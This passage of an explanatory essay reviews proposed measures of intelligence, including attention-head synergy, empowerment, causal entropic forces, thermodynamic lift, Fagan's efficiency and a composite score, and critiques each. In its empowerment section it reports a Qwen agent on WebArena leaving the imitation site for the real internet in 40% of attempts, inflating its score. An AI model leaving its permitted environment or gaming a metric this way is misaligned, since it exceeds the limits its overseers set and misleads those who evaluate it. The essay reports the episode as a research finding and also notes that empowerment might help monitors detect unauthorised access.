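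Researchers use pairs because the full decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable. Two sources give four kinds of information, three give 18, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. A language model can have hundreds of attention heads.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports an experiment on ten heads in GPT-2 that help it complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researchers disabled heads alone and in combination, and measured the effect on the model's preference for the right name. Three heads that seemed almost irrelevant alone made a clear contribution in pairs. The target here was the task itself, which is closer to what Riedl and Rosas ask for.

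It is unclear whether larger groups would add much more. In both guessing-game conditions with personas, three agents predicted the group's error no better than the best two of them. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) applied a different measure to sets of three heads in the first layers of language models and found every set redundant. This fits the pairwise finding that early layers are redundant, but the claim about a synergistic core depends on the middle layers.

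### Where one part ends

Synergy also depends on what counts as a part. If an electrician replaced the two stairwell switches with one four-position dial, the light could behave as before, but there would be only one part and so no synergy. Even with two switches, an observer could describe them by recording the position of the top one and whether the two differ. The second fact alone is enough to tell whether the light is on, so the synergy disappears although nothing in the stairwell has changed.

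Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a part. In a language model, the parts could be neurons, heads, experts or whole layers. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) instead treats the steps of a model's written reasoning as the parts. A step that only repeats earlier ones has no unique or synergistic information about the answer.

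The choice of component affects the results. Besides attention, the transformer layers in these studies contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which holds a large share of the weights. When Zhang, Shen and colleagues analysed the MLPs alone, they found a gradual rise in synergy towards the later middle layers instead of the sharp middle region.

Reducing each head's output to its size also discards information. A head could send different signals for "Paris" and "London" with the same strength, and the method would record the same number for both. The method may therefore miss some synergy between heads, and some of what it finds may concern only how strongly heads respond.

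### The brain as a yardstick

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues support their claim about intelligence partly by comparing language models with the human brain. They closely followed earlier research by Luppi and colleagues, which found mostly redundant interactions in brain regions that handle sensation and movement, and mostly synergistic ones in regions associated with complex thought. It also found more synergy in humans than in other primates. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that brains and language models developed the same organisation independently, which suggests that intelligence requires it.

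The formula for synergy contains no human data, but by this argument a network rates higher if it is organised like a human brain. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's terms, the argument replaces outward familiarity with inward familiarity. An intelligent system with a different organisation would rate lower, much as a helicopter fails the islanders' test of whether something flies like a seagull.

The two cases are also less independent than they seem. Language models learn from text that human brains produced, and the researchers chose attention heads as the parts because of their functional analogy to brain regions. Many systems with several stages may also have redundant activity near their inputs and outputs, whether or not they are intelligent. Researchers could test this by looking for a synergistic core in networks trained on one narrow task, such as CellARC's small transformer. If those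 networks had one too, a synergistic core would be a poor sign of general capability.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in language models without relying on a comparison with brains. They describe their claims as purely computational and don't argue that the two are equivalent.

### Synergy and consciousness

The extension of partial information decomposition used on attention heads is called "integrated information decomposition", which is easily confused with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it has causal powers as a whole that it would lose if divided into parts. Tononi calls this quantity Φ (phi).

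The synergy scores for attention heads are statistics calculated from recorded activity, whereas Φ depends on the physical causes and effects within a system. Two machines could run the same language model and have the same synergy scores but differ in Φ, so the scores do not measure Φ. Whether Φ measures consciousness is a separate dispute. Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of consciousness or even of sophisticated thought, because it also arises in very simple systems, such as models of how a contagion spreads.

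## Can intelligence be measured as a physical quantity?

Synergy describes how the parts of a system relate to one another. Other proposals measure a system's effects on the world, in bits, joules or probabilities. If one of these measures worked, researchers could in principle apply it to a bacterium, a robot or a language model without writing a test for each.

### Keeping options open

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) begins by observing that animals and people often seek things that give them more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, and money gives a person more opportunities. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available.

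They define an agent's empowerment as the most information its actions can carry into its later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor reading)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent that can reach any of four squares and tell them apart has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner where it can reach only two, it has 1 bit. Unreliable controls lower empowerment. If the controls in the corner reversed one command in ten, the agent would have 0.53 bits, the same as the phone line that reversed one report in ten. Control that the agent can't perceive doesn't add to its empowerment.

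Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's empowerment in a simulated grid with a signal source at the centre. The agent's sensor had 16 possible readings, and it could take four steps of limited length. At the best evolved settings, it had 4 bits of empowerment near the source but only 2.81 bits farther out, where it couldn't travel far enough to change its reading much. When they allowed longer jumps, the agent had 4 bits at all six positions they tested, which is the maximum for a sensor with 16 possible readings.

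Empowerment measures what an agent's body and surroundings allow it to do, whether or not the agent makes good use of them. Longer legs can therefore increase an agent's empowerment without making it more intelligent. A chess grandmaster and a beginner in the same position have the same empowerment because they have the same legal moves.

### What agents do with their options

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, therefore changed the definition. Their "effective empowerment" measures how much information, on average, an agent's actual actions carry about a later state, given the current state. Under this definition, the grandmaster and the beginner can get different scores. Song and colleagues expected agents with higher scores to earn more reward on average across many goals. Earlier theoretical work supports this if rewards are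 spread evenly over the possible states.

The main difficulty with language-model agents is that text can describe the same situation in many ways, so counting how often each state occurs doesn't work. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise which later observation followed a given situation, both with and without knowing the agent's action. The improvement from knowing the action gives an estimate of effective empowerment. In two simple games where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates ranked states in much the same order as the calculated values, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

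In those games, agents with higher effective empowerment generally earned more reward. Removing an agent's instruction to reason before acting lowered its rewards and cut its effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

The results on realistic tasks were mixed. Song and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on imitation websites. Scores and rewards were strongly correlated (0.83 to 0.94) in three of its four areas. The exception was online shopping, where the team suspects that reasoning about prices mattered more than navigating the site. With all four areas combined, the correlation was only 0.39. Simpler measures of the variety in an agent's behaviour correlated even less with rewards, at 0.16 or below.

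On customer-service tasks for an airline, three Qwen models of increasing size scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, matching the order of their rewards. On retail tasks, the order of the scores reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of these tasks, and the smaller ones made up a variety of invalid commands. Each mistake produced a different error message, so their actions strongly influenced what they saw next, which raised their scores. On WebArena, a Qwen model inflated its score by leaving the imitation Reddit for the real internet in 40% of its attempts.

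The score depends on the agents' goals, even though goals don't appear in the formula. An agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would have an effective empowerment of zero, however sensible its choice, because its actions would carry no information. The researchers therefore gave their agents many different goals to make their behaviour vary. People wrote some of the WebArena goals and a language model wrote others, and a different set of goals could produce different scores.

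Effective empowerment may be more useful for monitoring agents than for ranking them. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. Effective empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for typing the correct details and slightly below zero for typing wrong ones. The negative value comes from the approximation. The estimator had no prior information that passwords mattered, so a similar method might reveal when an agent gains access to something it shouldn't have.

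### A pendulum that stays upright

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a more directly physical version of keeping options open in *Causal Entropic Forces*. They describe a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures:

force = T × slope of S

S is the entropy of the paths the system could take over a fixed period, and T sets the strength of the force. The calculation assumes as little as possible about which path the system will take. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes this as giving all the available paths equal probability.

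A walker in a corridor of five squares has to move one square left or right at each step. It has four possible two-step paths from the middle square, three from either square next to the middle and two from either end. The entropy is therefore 2, 1.58 and 1 bits respectively, and the force pushes the walker towards the middle.

In simulations, the force produced behaviour that looked intelligent. Hewitt's *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* (2013) describes a pendulum on a sliding pivot that stabilised upside down, a position from which it could move in more ways. Wissner-Gross and Freer also report simple systems that showed a form of tool use and social cooperation.

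In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) argues that the force often vanishes. If time advances in steps and the same random disturbance acts everywhere, the entropy of the future paths is the same from every starting point. For example, with one fair coin toss per step, ten steps always have 10 bits of entropy, so the entropy has no slope to produce a force. A force appears in the corridor only because the walker has no choice at the ends. Kappen accepts that a force can appear when time is continuous, but says it then depends on a reference function that the original paper doesn't specify.

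Even if the mathematics were complete, the force would be a rule for generating behaviour, and measuring intelligence with it would take further work. An ordinary pendulum hangs down. Something else has to calculate its possible futures and push it to keep it upright in this way, and any intelligence presumably belongs to that controller. Having many possible futures also isn't always useful, since someone who wants to finish a book has to give up many other ways to spend the evening.

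### Making unlikely futures happen

Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, counts only futures that are both rare and valid. A future is rare if it would seldom happen passively, without the system's influence. It is valid if it meets the standards of the domain, such as a program that runs or an organism that survives. The measure is the "lift" that a system gives to these futures:

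lift = (P − δ) / δ

Here δ is their total probability under the passive baseline and P is their probability when the system acts. If a drifting boat reaches a certain harbour one time in 1,000 and a pilot gets it there nine times in ten, the pilot's lift is (0.9 − 0.001) / 0.001 = 899. A passive system has a lift of zero.

Chattopadhyay argues that neither randomness nor brute force can produce a high lift. Steering at random takes the boat to more unusual places but seldom to the harbour. A bigger engine doesn't help a pilot who doesn't know where the harbour is. A theorem makes the second point precise:

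lift ≤ (α − 1) × Φ

Φ is the share of the rare, valid futures that the system's internal model correctly identifies, weighted by their passive probability. α is the largest factor by which the system can multiply the probability of any of those futures. A pilot with an α of 1,000 who recognises only a tenth of the routes into the harbour can have a lift of at most 99.9. A second theorem is that a system with an accurate model and an effective way of acting on it comes close to the highest lift its powers allow. Both theorems concern what the system could achieve inside its own simulation, and it still has to carry out the plan in the real world.

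The argument against brute force is weaker than it looks because the theorem assumes that only futures the system has identified can become more likely. A winch that always pulled the boat into harbour on a cable would have a lift of 999 without modelling anything, so it breaks that assumption and the theorem doesn't cover it.

Lift also adds less to an ordinary success rate than one might expect from its basis in physics. Once somebody has chosen the valid futures and the baseline, δ is fixed, so the system with the higher success rate always has the higher lift. The pilot would rank the same among other pilots as in a test that recorded how often each one reached the harbour. Lift only adds a way to compare successes at different tasks, by giving more credit for outcomes that rarely happen on their own.

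That comparison leads to odd results. Food at room temperature almost never cools on its own while warming the kitchen, so a refrigerator would have an extremely high lift. Chattopadhyay gives the highest score to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones. The demon's score rises enormously with the amount of gas, although it only repeats the same simple choice for each molecule.

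### How GPT-5 got its score

The paper gives these figures, among others:

| System | Lift | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Passive gas | 0 | Follows from the definition |
| Simple feedback controller | 1 to 99 | Assumed to make valid futures 2 to 100 times as likely |
| GPT-5 | about 6 × 10¹³ | Estimate from the predictability of its prose |
| Expert human writer | about 5 × 10¹⁴ | Assumed to succeed almost every time |
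| Maxwell's demon (one example) | about 10³¹⁴⁶ | Calculation for an ideal case |

To score writing, Chattopadhyay estimates that there are 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of up to about 20 words. Chattopadhyay also estimates that 10 million of them are excellent, with qualities such as originality or literary force, based on 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. If the passive baseline picks interpretable sentences at random, it has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ chance of picking an excellent one. An expert who always wrote excellent sentences would therefore have a lift of 5 × 10¹⁴.

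Chattopadhyay measured how unpredictable GPT-5's prose was, using 197 long samples, and compared it with 4,341 texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. GPT-5's text averaged 0.74 bits per character and the books averaged 0.77. The difference adds up to 3 bits over a sentence of 100 characters, so Chattopadhyay set GPT-5's success rate at 1/2³, or one eighth, of the expert's, without anyone judging whether GPT-5's sentences were excellent.

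This step gives random text a higher score, although the definition was supposed to exclude randomness. A program typing letters and spaces at random would produce 4.75 bits per character. By the same calculation, its success rate would be 2³⁹⁸ times the expert's, which is impossible because the expert already succeeds almost every time. Chattopadhyay acknowledges that predictability is only a proxy and that the result is an order-of-magnitude estimate. But the method would be wrong even if the estimate were precise, so the table provides no evidence that expert writers are more intelligent than GPT-5.

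In this example, the people who decide which books are great also decide which futures are valid. Chattopadhyay holds that measuring anything requires choosing a baseline and a standard of validity, and does not consider this a defect. That is reasonable, and some standards depend less on taste than others. A proof checker, for instance, can verify a proof without relying on anyone's opinion. Somebody still has to decide which theorems are worth proving, since a computer could produce vast numbers of valid proofs of trivial sums.

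### Efficiency is not ability

In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) defines intelligence as an efficiency:

χ = W / I

W is the work that a system causes in its surroundings, and I is the information it irreversibly processes, in nats. Processing is irreversible when the earlier state can't be recovered, as when a computer resets a memory cell with no record of whether it held 0 or 1. By Landauer's principle, irreversible processing releases at least about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per nat at room temperature.

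Fagan calculates W by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the system had been passive. A system therefore gets no credit for watching an avalanche, but if it started the avalanche, it gets credit for everything that followed. Under this definition, a spark that burned down a forest could have an enormous χ, so Fagan offers a second version that counts only the part of W that serves a goal.

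The theory takes those goals as given. Fagan calls them "externally specified", and they enter the formula through an operator that picks out the relevant effects. The choice of goal matters. For example, a simple float switch on a floodgate processes very little information but releases a huge amount of water. It does extremely well if the goal is to lower the reservoir, but achieves nothing if the goal is to save water.

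Fagan has a more unusual way of setting a system's boundary, which for a language model could enclose one chip, a data centre, or the data centre and its power station. Fagan would choose the boundary and the internal description that maximise both χ and a companion measure, the work done per nat of information preserved. (Fagan calls the companion measure "consciousness", but only as a label for a physical quantity.) This avoids choosing the boundary by hand, but the two measures may peak at different boundaries, and somebody would then have to decide how to trade one off against the other. It also means that each system is scored under the description most favourable to it.

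A high χ doesn't mean that a system can do much. In this invented example, both systems pursue the same goal:

| System | Goal-directed work | Information irreversibly processed | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frugal | 10 joules | 2 nats | 5 joules per nat |
| Wasteful | 1,000 joules | 500 nats | 2 joules per nat |

The frugal system is two and a half times as intelligent by Fagan's definition, but the wasteful one does 100 times as much work. If the job is carrying sand, 100 frugal systems could do it together and use less information, but having more of them may not help with a hard problem that none can solve alone. Anyone worried about what an AI system could do needs to know about its ability, though its efficiency may matter more to whoever pays its electricity bill.

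Work in joules is also a poor measure of achievement. Printing a proof of a famous theorem takes less work than opening a garage door. Fagan's W could include what people later do because of the proof, but then somebody has to choose how many years to count.

Fagan's framework is ambitious, with applications to quantum measurement and gravity, but nobody appears to have calculated χ for a language model. Measuring a data centre's electricity use wouldn't be enough to calculate it, because real computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Researchers would also have to determine which distinctions the model destroys and which of its effects serve the goal.

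### Adding three scores together

Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, take a more practical approach. They want to help engineers design groups of simple machines, such as drone swarms, that are adaptable but stay under control. Their October 2026 paper includes a measure of intelligence with three parts:

S = w₁A + w₂I + w₃K

- A is adaptive behaviour, scored by how well the system does at a task.
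- I is the integration of information. The researchers prefer a measure called effective information, which is how much a system's next state reveals about its current one when every current state is equally likely. If four states lead to four different ones, it is 2 bits, and if all four lead to the same one, it is zero.
- K is causal modelling, or how accurately the system predicts the results of interventions in its environment.

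The weights are equal by default, after a correction for how much each part varies. Li and colleagues call a group's intelligence emergent if its S is higher than its best member's and their method of summarising the group's behaviour can't explain the gain. This definition compares a group with its members, so it doesn't require an ability to appear suddenly.

They claim that this verdict won't change with the weights if at least two parts improve, the gains and losses are of similar size, and each weight is between 0.1 and 0.6. But it can change under these conditions. Suppose a group scores one point higher than its best member on A and I but one point lower on K. With equal weights, S is a third of a point higher for the group. With weights of 0.2 for A, 0.2 for I and 0.6 for K, it is 0.2 points lower.

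The researchers say S still needs to be validated. They ran their pilot study only to check that the procedure worked, using simulated groups of 30 and 40 simple agents that covered an area or searched for food. The estimates of I and K were insensitive, so the pilot provides little evidence about two of the three parts. Even if those estimates become reliable, A will remain an ordinary task score that depends on which tasks people choose.

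### Physics and the five checks

Effective empowerment is the only measure with evidence from real AI agents on the first check, whether it predicts success on other tasks. It predicted rewards well in some settings but put them in the wrong order in another, and the models tested are now old. Chattopadhyay measured the predictability of text from GPT-5, but not anything the model achieved.

Arbitrary choices affect all these measures. Lift depends on the baseline and the valid futures, χ on the boundary and S on the weights. Empowerment depends on how many steps ahead researchers look. An agent that needs five steps to escape from a room might have little empowerment over four steps and a lot over six.

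The strongest argument for physical measures is that they can be used to compare differently built systems, since brains, computers and bacteria all obey the same physical laws. But a common unit doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If two robots have the same motors and software, the one with the sharper camera may have more empowerment because it can distinguish more outcomes. Comparing a brain's χ with a computer's would also depend on which changes in each count as destroying information.

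Most of these measures are easy to raise without raising capability. A programmer could give an agent 1,024 buttons, each of which displays a different meaningless number. The agent would gain up to 10 bits of empowerment but could do nothing new that mattered. The varied error messages in the retail test unintentionally had the same effect. S may be harder to inflate because it has three parts, but a developer could still train a system for the task behind A.

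Human judgment is still needed, mainly to decide which effects matter. Universal intelligence has a similar gap because it takes its rewards as given. The original form of empowerment avoids the problem by treating all distinguishable outcomes as equally important, so the agent with 1,024 useless buttons scores higher than a doctor choosing between two treatments.
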